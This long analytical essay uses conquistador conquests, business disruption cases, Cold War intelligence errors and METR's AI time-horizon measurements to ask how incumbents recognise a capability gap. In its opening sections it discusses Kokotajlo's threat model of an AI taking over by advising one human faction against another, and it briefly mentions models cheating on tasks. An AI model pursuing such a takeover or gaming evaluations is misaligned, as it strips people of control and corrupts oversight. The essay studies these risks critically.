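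In February 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, used both conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that an AI system might take over the world without overwhelming power. He added a third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who between 1506 and 1513 carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him.

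Kokotajlo thinks three such successes, by men from one corner of Europe within a few decades, are too many to attribute to luck or genius. He thinks better weapons were necessary but not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors, given all of Cortés's equipment and trained to use it, would have conquered Mexico without the Spaniards, even though they knew the country far better. He concludes that the Spaniards also had more "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which came mostly from experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

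From this Kokotajlo infers that a party can sometimes win quickly even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, has only a modest lead in technology and skill, knows little about its opponents and is quarrelling internally. An AI system in that position might have no army of robots, but it might advise one human faction against another and end up in control of the winners. He calls the cases suggestive but says they prove nothing about AI.

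The thought experiment with the 500 warriors is a weaker test than it looks, because it gives them Cortés's equipment but not his ships or his contacts across the Atlantic. Townsend considers these more important than any weapon or horse the Spaniards had with them. The warriors might have failed for lack of supplies rather than a lack of cunning.

Kokotajlo also says the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes. But in 1528 Narváez, who had earlier tried to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of the party reached Mexico. The expedition may have failed partly because Florida had no empire to seize. The Maya, already divided among many small states, were also much harder to subdue than the Mexica. An invader can take over a centralized state by capturing its ruler, but that does not work where no single ruler commands obedience.

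The size of the Spaniards' technical lead depended heavily on the terrain. Townsend calls the military divide "huge", and on open ground it was. In the campaign Cortés began after his expulsion from Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards fought for several weeks and through numerous battles before the first of them died of his wounds. But on at least two occasions enemies ambushed and killed more than forty Spaniards in narrow gorges, and the Spaniards suffered their heaviest losses of the war on the causeways out of Tenochtitlan. Their lead in those places could fairly be called "modest", but the Mexica and the Incas could not always choose where to fight.

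### What the historians dispute

Townsend finds little evidence for the popular story that Moctezuma was paralysed because he took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, a god who had promised to return from the east. If the story were true, a mistaken frame of evaluation would explain much of the conquest. But Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god. Cholula, the one city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was prominent, was the only one to mount a concerted attack on Cortés as he marched to the capital. The familiar version of the story first appeared in the 1560s, in a history that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Mexican students.

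Those students came from the families of priests and nobles, who might be blamed for not foreseeing the invasion. They had good reason to report that their grandfathers had read the omens correctly. The warnings were probably added to the story after the invasion.

The Mexica did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which Spaniards translated as "god" but which could also mean a powerful being or a person who impersonated a deity in a ceremony. The Mexica identified people by their home town or their role in society, and the newcomers had neither, so *teotl* may have been the closest word available. Some coastal villagers reportedly thought at first that a horse and its rider were one creature, but corrected themselves within days. The Mexica probably weren't in awe of the Spaniards as gods, because they later told a story about a Spanish catapult that dropped its stone almost straight down, after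 which the Spaniards jabbed their fingers in one another's faces.

Matthew Restall, another historian of the conquest, also rejects the legend in his 2003 book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, according to Publishers Weekly's review. Kokotajlo rejects it too, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

Smallpox is a more serious problem for Kokotajlo. It reached Tenochtitlan after the Spaniards had fled, and it killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, before the end of 1520. In Peru an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro's march, and the fight over the succession became the civil war. Critics, including Matthew Barnett, told Kokotajlo he had badly underrated the role of disease. He added a caveat that such conquests may require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

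He gives several reasons for discounting disease. It killed the Spaniards' local allies too, it played no part in Afonso's victories, and the Spaniards would have been vastly outnumbered in any case. An empire of five million that lost nine-tenths of its people would still have had a thousand inhabitants for each of Cortés's 500 men. That example assumes a much higher death toll than the Mexica had suffered by 1521, which favors his critics. But it also assumes that a state's strength falls in proportion to its population. An epidemic also kills commanders, interrupts harvests and leaves survivors nursing the sick, so a state that loses half its people may lose far more than half its ability to organize an army. The disagreement depends mostly on how much of that ability is lost, which neither side has measured.

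Kokotajlo wrote down his predictions before he read the first of the histories. In *predictions questions about conquistadors* he scores them and concludes that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. His main evidence is that Cortés "ruled all Mexico for several months" before the disease arrived, with Moctezuma as his prisoner.

Townsend, building on work by Francis Brooks, thinks this probably never happened. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so Cortés had a legal reason to claim that Moctezuma had surrendered at once. Yet Cortés sent nobody news of his triumph during the months when he was supposedly in control. One of his captains recalled that no one could go farther than a musket shot from their quarters without permission. Townsend thinks Cortés was a guest until April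 1520, when Narváez's arrival left him with nothing to lose and he put Moctezuma in irons. If so, Kokotajlo's best evidence that the Spaniards could have managed without smallpox is a story Cortés told to protect himself.

Kokotajlo scored his predictions against William Prescott's history, written in the first half of the nineteenth century. Dyck's review describes how recent historians have tried to get away from Prescott's version, in which brave and resourceful Europeans do nearly everything that matters. A reader looking for evidence of Spanish cunning would find plenty in Prescott's history.

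The other large omission in the traditional account is the native armies. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his force. Restall describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. He now objects to the phrase "native allies", which he used in his own book, because it was often local leaders who sought out the Spaniards.

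Kokotajlo can reply that this is what he meant by diplomacy. The Spaniards persuaded other people to do most of the fighting, then broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. In Townsend's harsher account of the persuasion, Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala made peace with him. The allies who left during the siege returned after another ship brought powder and crossbows. They seem to have shrewdly judged Spanish strength by how well Cortés could resupply.

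If local leaders recruited Cortés as much as he recruited them, he needed less cunning than Kokotajlo supposes. That doesn't make the precedent more reassuring, because a newcomer may not need to be a brilliant diplomat if the incumbent's enemies are already looking for help.

A commenter who recommended Restall's work to Kokotajlo objected that the Spaniards had not conquered these regions by the 1530s, since most people there remained outside their control for much longer. Kokotajlo answered that what matters to the people under attack is their "window of opportunity" to resist, not whether the invaders have full control. If they have no realistic chance of expelling the invaders after a certain date, they have lost by that date, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. He worries that people might have decades to make advanced AI safe, or only a year. The same condition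 applies to a detector, and it does not depend on his claims about cunning.

### What misjudged technology can explain

Misjudged technology explains the capture of Atahualpa better than it explains any other event in the two conquests. He had seen a horse, but not what cavalry and guns could do to a crowd in a closed square. He also misjudged what the Spaniards intended. Kokotajlo lists three Inca errors: letting Pizarro past their defences, walking unarmed into the ambush, and obeying the captive emperor afterwards. All three came at least as much from trusting the Spaniards as from underrating their weapons.

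The civil war also made the disaster at Cajamarca more damaging, because Atahualpa's enemies had no wish to rescue him and some of them welcomed the Spaniards. Misjudgement cannot explain Manco's failure at Cuzco in 1536, since by then he knew what horses could do and had found ways to fight them.

Failure to recognize the gap explains less in Mexico. The Mexica underestimated cannon and the boats the Spaniards used on the lake until they had faced them, and lost battles as a result. Kokotajlo thinks they never fully learned to stop cavalry with pikes, which might have been their best defence. But Moctezuma's decision to let Cortés into the city looks more like a choice between bad options than a failure to see how strong Cortés was.

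Historians still disagree about which weapons mattered. Restall gives most of the credit to the long steel sword, but *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, argues that this claim is weak. Townsend, Cartwright and Kokotajlo all stress the horse. SuperSummary, a study guide to Restall's book, quotes his warning that explaining everything by weapons is "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth". That is a fair criticism of explanations that rely on weapons alone, but the evidence from the open battlefield is too strong to treat weapons as a minor factor.

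Of the Spaniards' technologies, the Mexica were least able to judge shipping. Moctezuma's painters could count the men, horses and boats on the beach, but not the ships that had yet to sail. The Mexica killed around half of Cortés's men in 1520, but ten months later he had about 900. The man who warned Moctezuma that others would follow the first explorers was right about the danger, though he could not have known how many would come or how soon.

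Townsend believes that some European expedition was bound to defeat the Mexica eventually. On that view, better judgement could have delayed the conquest or changed its terms, but not prevented it. Kokotajlo disagrees, and thinks that if the Mexica had watched the Spaniards in Europe and the Caribbean for twenty years beforehand, they would have crushed Cortés and many larger invasions after him. Nobody can test either claim. The fall of Tenochtitlan could have given the Incas eleven years' notice, but the news apparently never reached them, whereas Pizarro had talked to Cortés before he set out.

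## How often incumbents see the gap in time, or see one that is not there

Famous failures can show how incumbents fail to recognize a capability gap, but not how often. Historians study Pearl Harbor, and business schools teach the fall of Nokia, because an incumbent lost badly. Few books are written about incumbents that judged a new rival correctly and carried on.

Suppose 1,000 incumbents each face a new rival. 600 take the rival seriously, and 10 of them collapse anyway. The other 400 dismiss it; in 350 cases the rival fails, and in 50 the incumbent collapses. Most incumbents in this example took the rival seriously, and seven in eight dismissals did no harm. But a researcher who studies only the 60 collapses may conclude that incumbents usually fail to see the threat, because 83% of those that collapsed had dismissed the rival.

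### Why good companies fail

Christensen (1997) developed the best-known theory of how incumbents lose, in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, by looking for failures among the best firms and asking why they happened. He studied hard disk drives after a friend pointed out that geneticists learn from fruit flies, which live and die within a day. Disk-drive technology changed so fast that he could watch several generations of leading firms come and go, but he admitted that no other industry had been like it.

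Christensen distinguished sustaining innovations, which improve a product in ways its main customers already value, from disruptive ones. A disruptive innovation is worse by those customers' standards at first, but it is cheaper, smaller or simpler, and it appeals to customers whom the incumbents hardly serve. It then improves until the main customers find it good enough. *A Literature Review of Disruptive Innovation Theory* (Konno, 2026) reports Christensen's count of 116 new technologies in disk drives. Established firms led in all 111 that were sustaining. Newcomers led in the five disruptive ones, and no leading incumbent kept its position afterwards.

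In this theory, managers may know all about the new technology and still turn it down because their best customers don't want it and its profit margins are low. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, give the example of the large American steel mills, which saw their smaller rivals, the "minimills", but gave up the market for cheap reinforcing bars to them. Leaving looked sensible because the large mills judged their products by percentage margin. They might have stayed if they had judged them by profit per ton.

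### Testing the theory on its own examples

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had discussed in two books. As they describe in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), they surveyed and interviewed experts on each case, and did not mention disruption until the end of the conversation. They wanted to know how many cases had four elements of the theory:

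| Element | Cases that had it, of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents had been improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| The improvements outran what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond to the newcomer | 47 (61%) |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

The second element of Christensen's theory, which he called overshoot, weakened the theory most. When asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, a doctor replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?"

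The survey did not cover whether incumbents saw the threat coming, but its totals limit how many cases a failure to see it could explain. Such a failure could have been decisive only where the incumbent was able to respond and then floundered, which was true in between 18 and 47 of the 77 cases. Some incumbents did misjudge their rivals. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef because it was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed. Others had little choice. An established airline would have needed different aircraft, workers, airports and gates to copy a low-cost carrier like Southwest.

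King and Baatartogtokh consulted 79 experts on 77 cases, so most verdicts probably rest on a single expert's judgement. Two of the three contributors to Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman's *Debating Disruptive Innovation* dispute their conclusions. The third, Ezra Zuckerman, suggests that overshoot is not essential to the theory. Without overshoot, the theory would fit more of the cases, about 20 of the 77 if the other three elements were independent of one another.

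Christensen and colleagues argue that the theory concerns the loss of leadership, so critics who count only firms leaving the market miss the point. That is a fair criticism of some studies but not of King and Baatartogtokh's, because they told interviewees that floundering could mean losing a significant share of the market. Christensen and colleagues also argue that some exceptions support the theory. Hewlett-Packard, which led in laser printers, went on to lead in disruptive inkjets, but only after giving them to an independent unit. This defence can be tested because it does not cover every survivor. An incumbent that succeeded without a separate unit would count against the theory.

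Their other evidence comes from predictions. Christensen and two co-authors forecast what would happen in six industries and were right about four. In another trial, students tried to pick which of Intel's internal ventures had survived. They did no better than chance before learning the theory, and their success rate rose by about half afterwards. But Christensen has also used the theory to make wrong predictions. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower warned that disk-drive makers were wrongly ignoring 1.8-inch drives. When an executive named Gary Marks disagreed, they told him he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Larger drives won, and nobody makes the 1.8-inch kind any more, so the warning was a false alarm in Christensen's own favourite industry. He also missed one of the biggest upheavals outside it when he predicted that the iPhone would not succeed.

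### Slow on purpose

The economist Mitsuru Igami explains the disk drive case differently. In an early version of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2013), he writes that firms across the industry widely shared the plan for future products, so incumbents knew which drives were coming. Even so, only about half of them ever moved to a new drive size, and those that did moved about two years after the newcomers.

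One reason incumbents are slow to launch new products is cannibalization, the loss of a firm's existing sales to its own new product. If a new drive would earn $120 million but take $80 million from the old one, an incumbent gains $40 million by launching it, while a newcomer gains the full $120 million. An incumbent also has a reason to hurry, because an early launch may discourage rivals. Igami used industry records from 1981 to 1998 to estimate how strong these motives were during the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. When he simulated each incumbent as two separate firms, one making old drives and the other free to launch new ones, the gap between incumbents and newcomers shrank by half. The published version, Igami (2017), attributes at least 57% of the gap to cannibalization. Incumbents were slow even though the change would have cost them less than it cost newcomers.

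The model cannot rule out misjudgement, because it assumes that every firm correctly foresaw demand and costs. It shows only that well-informed incumbents could have behaved much as the real ones did. Even so, this means that a slow response does not prove an incumbent failed to see the gap.

An incumbent that plans to wait also needs to know how long it can safely wait. Christensen's diagrams show technologies improving along smooth lines, which would make the date of a crossing easy to estimate. In 2005, marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance improves in steps separated by long pauses, and that the curves of competing technologies seldom cross just once. In one of their examples, gas-discharge lighting stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, then regained the lead after almost 20 years. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood,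 James and colleagues, 2012) proposed a forecasting model called Step And Wait to replace rules that assume smooth improvement, such as Moore's law.

When a technology's performance stops improving for a while, it looks the same whether it is about to jump or has reached its limit. Tellis warns in the American Marketing Association's *How Market Incumbents Can Navigate Disruptive Technology Change* (2021) that incumbents often wait until the new market is big enough to be profitable, by which time performance may already have jumped. But waiting often turns out well. Sood and Tellis found in *Demystifying Disruption* (2011) that potentially disruptive technologies rarely disrupt firms, and that incumbents introduce them as often as newcomers do.

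### Kodak had a forecast

Kodak, the American film company, saw digital photography coming very early, although it is often cited as an incumbent that missed a new technology. In 1975 Steven Sasson, one of its engineers, built a digital camera that weighed about eight pounds and took 23 seconds to record a 10,000-pixel black-and-white picture on a cassette tape. In 1981, after Sony announced an electronic camera, Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, led a study of how soon such cameras might threaten film. His team looked at equipment cost, picture quality and how well the parts would work together. The team concluded that digital photography could replace film and that Kodak had about ten years to prepare.

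The forecast was, if anything, too pessimistic, since film sales held up until around 2000. Kodak spent billions of dollars on digital research, and by 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. It still filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Film had been profitable because customers kept buying more of it, whereas many firms could make a digital camera from standard electronic parts. Phones then took most of the camera market.

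According to King and Baatartogtokh, Kodak's rival Fujifilm survived by using its knowledge of chemicals and information technology to move into coatings, cosmetics and document processing, not by winning in digital cameras. Kodak would not have learned to do that from a good forecast for photography. One study that Christensen and colleagues summarize blames complacent middle managers and a rigid bureaucracy at Kodak, so parts of the company may have ignored what its analysts knew. But the company as a whole had noticed the threat and had more than twenty years to act.

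Recognition by senior managers does seem to help incumbents respond. In a 2003 paper, Sarah Kaplan, Fiona Murray and Rebecca Henderson examined how fifteen large drug companies responded to biotechnology from the 1970s to the 1990s. They measured senior managers' attention by how much the companies' annual letters to shareholders discussed biotechnology, and the companies' response by the number of biotechnology patents. Companies whose senior managers paid more attention to biotechnology later patented more in it.

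This is better evidence than a list of famous failures, because the letters record what managers wrote before anyone knew the outcome. But managers write such letters to impress investors, and a company that has already hired biologists has more to write about. Patents are also an early stage of a response. A later study by Rahul Kapoor and Thomas Klueter found that drug companies often invested in research on gene therapy and monoclonal antibodies (a class of drugs) without turning it into products, because the products did not fit the way they made money.

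### Japan's eleven years of notice

Japan learned from China's defeat in the First Opium War without fighting in it. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from Edo (now Tokyo), allowed Dutch and Chinese merchants to trade at Nagasaki and required the Dutch to report on world affairs. News of the war arrived from 1840. Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki official who had studied Dutch gunnery, told the government that China was losing because its guns were out of date, and he demonstrated Western artillery near Edo in 1841. The next year the shogunate withdrew its order to fire on foreign ships and told coastal officials to give them fuel and water instead.

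The sense of urgency faded. Officials arrested Takashima in 1842 after a rival accused him of plotting. In 1844 the Dutch king cited China's fate in a letter urging Japan to open its ports, and the shogunate refused. In 1852 the Dutch warned that an American squadron was coming to demand a treaty. The shogunate made few preparations, and when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships in July 1853, it had no good way to resist him. It signed a treaty the following March.

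After Perry's first visit, the shogunate moved quickly. It freed Takashima, started building gun batteries off Edo, lifted its old ban on large ships, and ordered warships from the Dutch. The Dutch opened a naval school at Nagasaki in 1855. In 1858 the American consul, Townsend Harris, used China's latest defeat by Britain and France to press for a trade treaty, and the shogunate agreed to one without a war.

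Japan had several advantages over China. Its officials could study the defeat of China, a stronger neighbour, and had no lost battles of their own to hide. Japan also faced less pressure from Britain, which cared more about trade with China. Japan's domains, semi-independent territories under their own lords, could act when the central government would not. One domain, Saga, was casting iron cannon in a Western-style furnace before Perry arrived. Two others, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought Western warships in 1863 and 1864 and lost. They kept their independence, learned from the defeats what the gap was, and then bought Western weapons.

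With only two countries to compare, nobody can say which advantage mattered most. China also had people who understood the danger. The scholar Wei Yuan wrote a long work on foreign countries and how to defend against them, which Japanese publishers reprinted many times in the 1850s. It also matters whether the incumbent is the country or its government. Japan kept its independence, but Satsuma and Chōshū used their new strength to overthrow the shogunate in 1868, within thirty years of the warnings it had received.

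### Missiles that nobody had built

Incumbents also see gaps that do not exist. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Americans began to fear a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles large enough to make a surprise attack tempting. Official American estimates changed enormously over the next four years:

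| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in operation |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 to 6 launchers |

The 1958 figure was an estimate of what Soviet industry could build if its leaders chose to, but many readers treated it as a forecast. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about missile production. But he built only a few launch pads for his first missile, the R-7, because it was so large and slow to fuel, and waited for a better model. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy gave much lower ones.

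American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union until May 1960 and found no missile sites outside the test ranges. Even if the photographs covered only a fifth of the possible locations, they would have had only about a 0.4% chance of missing all of 25 randomly placed sites. But the sites would not have been placed at random, and anyone who believed in the gap could say they were in the areas the planes had not reached. In August 1960 a satellite in the secret Corona programme returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 analysts had seen enough of the likely locations to cut their estimate to 10 to 25, which meant the missile gap was in America's favour.

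By then John F. Kennedy had used the supposed Soviet lead in his 1960 presidential campaign. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But in 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had been too low for much of the 1960s, as though the analysts had overcorrected.

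### The fighter with the big wings

The MiG-25, a Soviet jet that first appeared in public in 1967, broke world records for speed and altitude. In 1971 radar operators tracked one over the Sinai at more than three times the speed of sound. Western analysts saw its huge engines and broad wings and feared a long-range fighter that could outfly and outturn anything in the West.

On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected by landing his MiG-25 at Hakodate in Japan. Japanese and American specialists took it apart and found that it was made mostly of steel and needed its big wings to lift its own weight. It turned poorly, and Belenko said it could fly only about 300 kilometres from its base and return. Flying above about 2.8 times the speed of sound was likely to ruin its engines, so no squadron could have repeated the flight over the Sinai every day. The Soviets had designed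 the plane to climb fast and intercept high-flying bombers and spy planes, not to dogfight.

The records were real, but analysts wrongly assumed that the plane would be as good at everything else, and that Soviet designers had used a large wing for the same reason American designers would have. Kasper's engineers had made a similar mistake about Canon's aligner, but it led them to worry too little rather than too much.

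The harm from this alarm is hard to measure. Fear of the MiG-25 strengthened the case for the American F-15 fighter and influenced its design, but the Air Force already wanted a new fighter after its experience in Vietnam, and the F-15 was excellent. The MiG-25 also posed some threat. An Iraqi one probably shot down an American F/A-18 on the first night of the Gulf War in 1991.

### Are incumbents blind?

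Incumbents often misjudge a newcomer that does poorly on the measures they trust, but the evidence falls well short of showing that they systematically fail to see a decisive gap. Disk-drive makers knew which products were coming, Kodak had a forecast and the shogunate had the Dutch reports. All of them still responded late or badly, and more awareness alone would not have solved their problems.

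Nobody has worked out how often incumbents see the gap in time, or see one that is not there. A researcher would need a list of challengers drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed, including those that failed, and a record of what each incumbent believed at the time. Kaplan, Murray and Henderson had something like that record for one industry. King and Baatartogtokh's cases are not such a list, because Christensen and Raynor had picked them as examples of disruption. Even among these cases, nearly four in ten incumbents did not flounder.

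The missile gap and the MiG-25 also count against the idea that incumbents consistently lean towards complacency. In both cases, analysts lacked a crucial fact about a secretive rival and relied on an assumption instead. Because they had recently been surprised or impressed, they overestimated the rival. Lowering the threshold for alarm would have made these mistakes worse. The arguments went on for years before satellite film and a defecting pilot supplied the missing facts.

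## What happens when an AI system outgrows its tests

Nobody in the West could examine a MiG-25 until a pilot defected with one, whereas people who evaluate AI systems can usually run the system itself as often as their budget allows. But a test measures only whether a system can do the tasks in it. Once two systems can do nearly all of those tasks, they get nearly the same score, even if one is much better. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, and how quickly it sets in can be estimated with a branch of statistics developed for school and aptitude tests.

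### How much information a question yields

Item response theory puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the probability P of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a system's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability P of a correct answer is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The information a question yields about ability is P × (1 − P), which is greatest when the result is hardest to predict.

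| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed to match one well-chosen question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 101 |

The standard error of a test is inversely proportional to the square root of the total information its questions provide. A hundred questions of the right difficulty measure ability with a standard error of 0.2 units. For someone four units more able, the same questions give a standard error of about 0.75, and the examiner would need some 1,400 such questions to get back to 0.2.

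A perfect score is worse because it sets no upper limit on ability. Suppose a test-taker correctly answers twenty equally difficult questions. Someone whose ability is 1.8 units above the questions' difficulty would do this only 5% of the time, so the test-taker's ability is probably higher. But someone five units above would do it 87% of the time, and someone ten units above would almost always do it. The score is consistent with both of these ability levels, and more correct answers to questions of the same difficulty would only raise the lower limit.

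### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, expresses the ability of AI models in units that people can picture. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It chooses tools and prompts that suit the model on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a curve:

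log odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(a ÷ b). The curve is close to Rasch's model, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. If a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 0.6, it should complete about 14% of sixteen-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take people about 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people about two hours. It does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, or that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian,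 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running a model again on the same task therefore adds little information, and METR needs more and harder tasks to measure stronger models.

### The ceiling arrives

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The larger collection gave a much tighter result for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier and then followed with Opus 4.6.

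| Model and analysis | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, old tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Opus 4.5, new tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Opus 4.6, as first published in February | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |
| Opus 4.6, corrected in March | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, as the theory predicts. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. METR had plenty of tasks that would have shown the limits of a weaker model, but only 31 tasks of eight hours or more to find the limits of this one. In April, the journalist Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

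The March correction fixed a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following its data too closely. In a note by Alexander Barry, METR (2026) explains that the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Near the ceiling, the data constrain the curve so weakly that the analyst's choices begin to affect the estimate. The correction replaced the estimate of 14.5 hours with one of 12 hours after eleven days. This did not change the general picture, since 12 hours is well within the first interval, but anyone who had quoted 14.5 hours without the interval had left out that uncertainty.

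Faulty tasks matter more near the ceiling too. If 2% of the questions in a test are impossible, a flawless test-taker scores 98%, and Rasch's formula places that person 3.9 units above the questions, as though that were the limit of their ability. In January, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

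### Harder tasks, and work that needs judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them.

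The new doubling time of about 110 days, or 3.6 months, is much shorter than the seven months METR reported in 2025, but the earlier figure covered the whole period from 2019. In January, using only models released since 2023, METR had already found a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. Most of the drop was therefore visible before the harder tasks existed. Results on those tasks show the faster pace continuing beyond the range the old tasks could measure.

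The update also includes open-ended tasks whose results no program can check. *Newsroom America's METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks (2026)*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier to apply where a computer can recognize success. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and said he was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

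A score of zero is as uninformative as a perfect one, because P × (1 − P) is close to zero at either end. A task that every model fails cannot separate a model that is nearly good enough from one that is far from it. METR found that models were improving on work that is hard to score. An overseer who only counted the useful evaluations that models produced would see no progress until the first one appeared.

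Measurement is also getting slower and more expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The hours needed rise in proportion to task length, which has to double every 3.6 months to keep up with the horizon. A 600-hour task would take one person about 3.6 months of full-time work, and the horizon would have doubled again by then. METR can avoid some of this by estimating task lengths instead of timing people, as it already did for most of its longest tasks. It can also use other evidence, as it did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data.

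### How far to trust the numbers

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks by fitting the relationship without requiring a straight line. They found it was close to straight except between about two and thirty minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Extending the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains on the chart.

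The correction moved the horizons of some GPT-4-era models outside METR's published intervals, but it barely changed the estimates for the strongest models. It also did not change the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. They are more worried that tasks longer than those in the collection may not follow the same line. Another flat stretch could make a modest improvement look like a leap, and a steeper stretch would make a large improvement look modest.

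Another source of error is the time people take to complete each task, which METR treats as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the calculation in November with realistic uncertainty about these times, and the intervals widened by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. If the times were all off in the same direction by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, since an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate.

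That protection fails if the error grows with the length of the task. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, whose times would then understate the length of the long tasks but not the short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR has not released the necessary data. For now, the growth rate deserves more confidence than any single horizon. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) shows that even accurate measurements of past progress fit several very different forecasts.

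The technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work are far shorter than the charts imply. He compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons inferred from a separate index of AI capability. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

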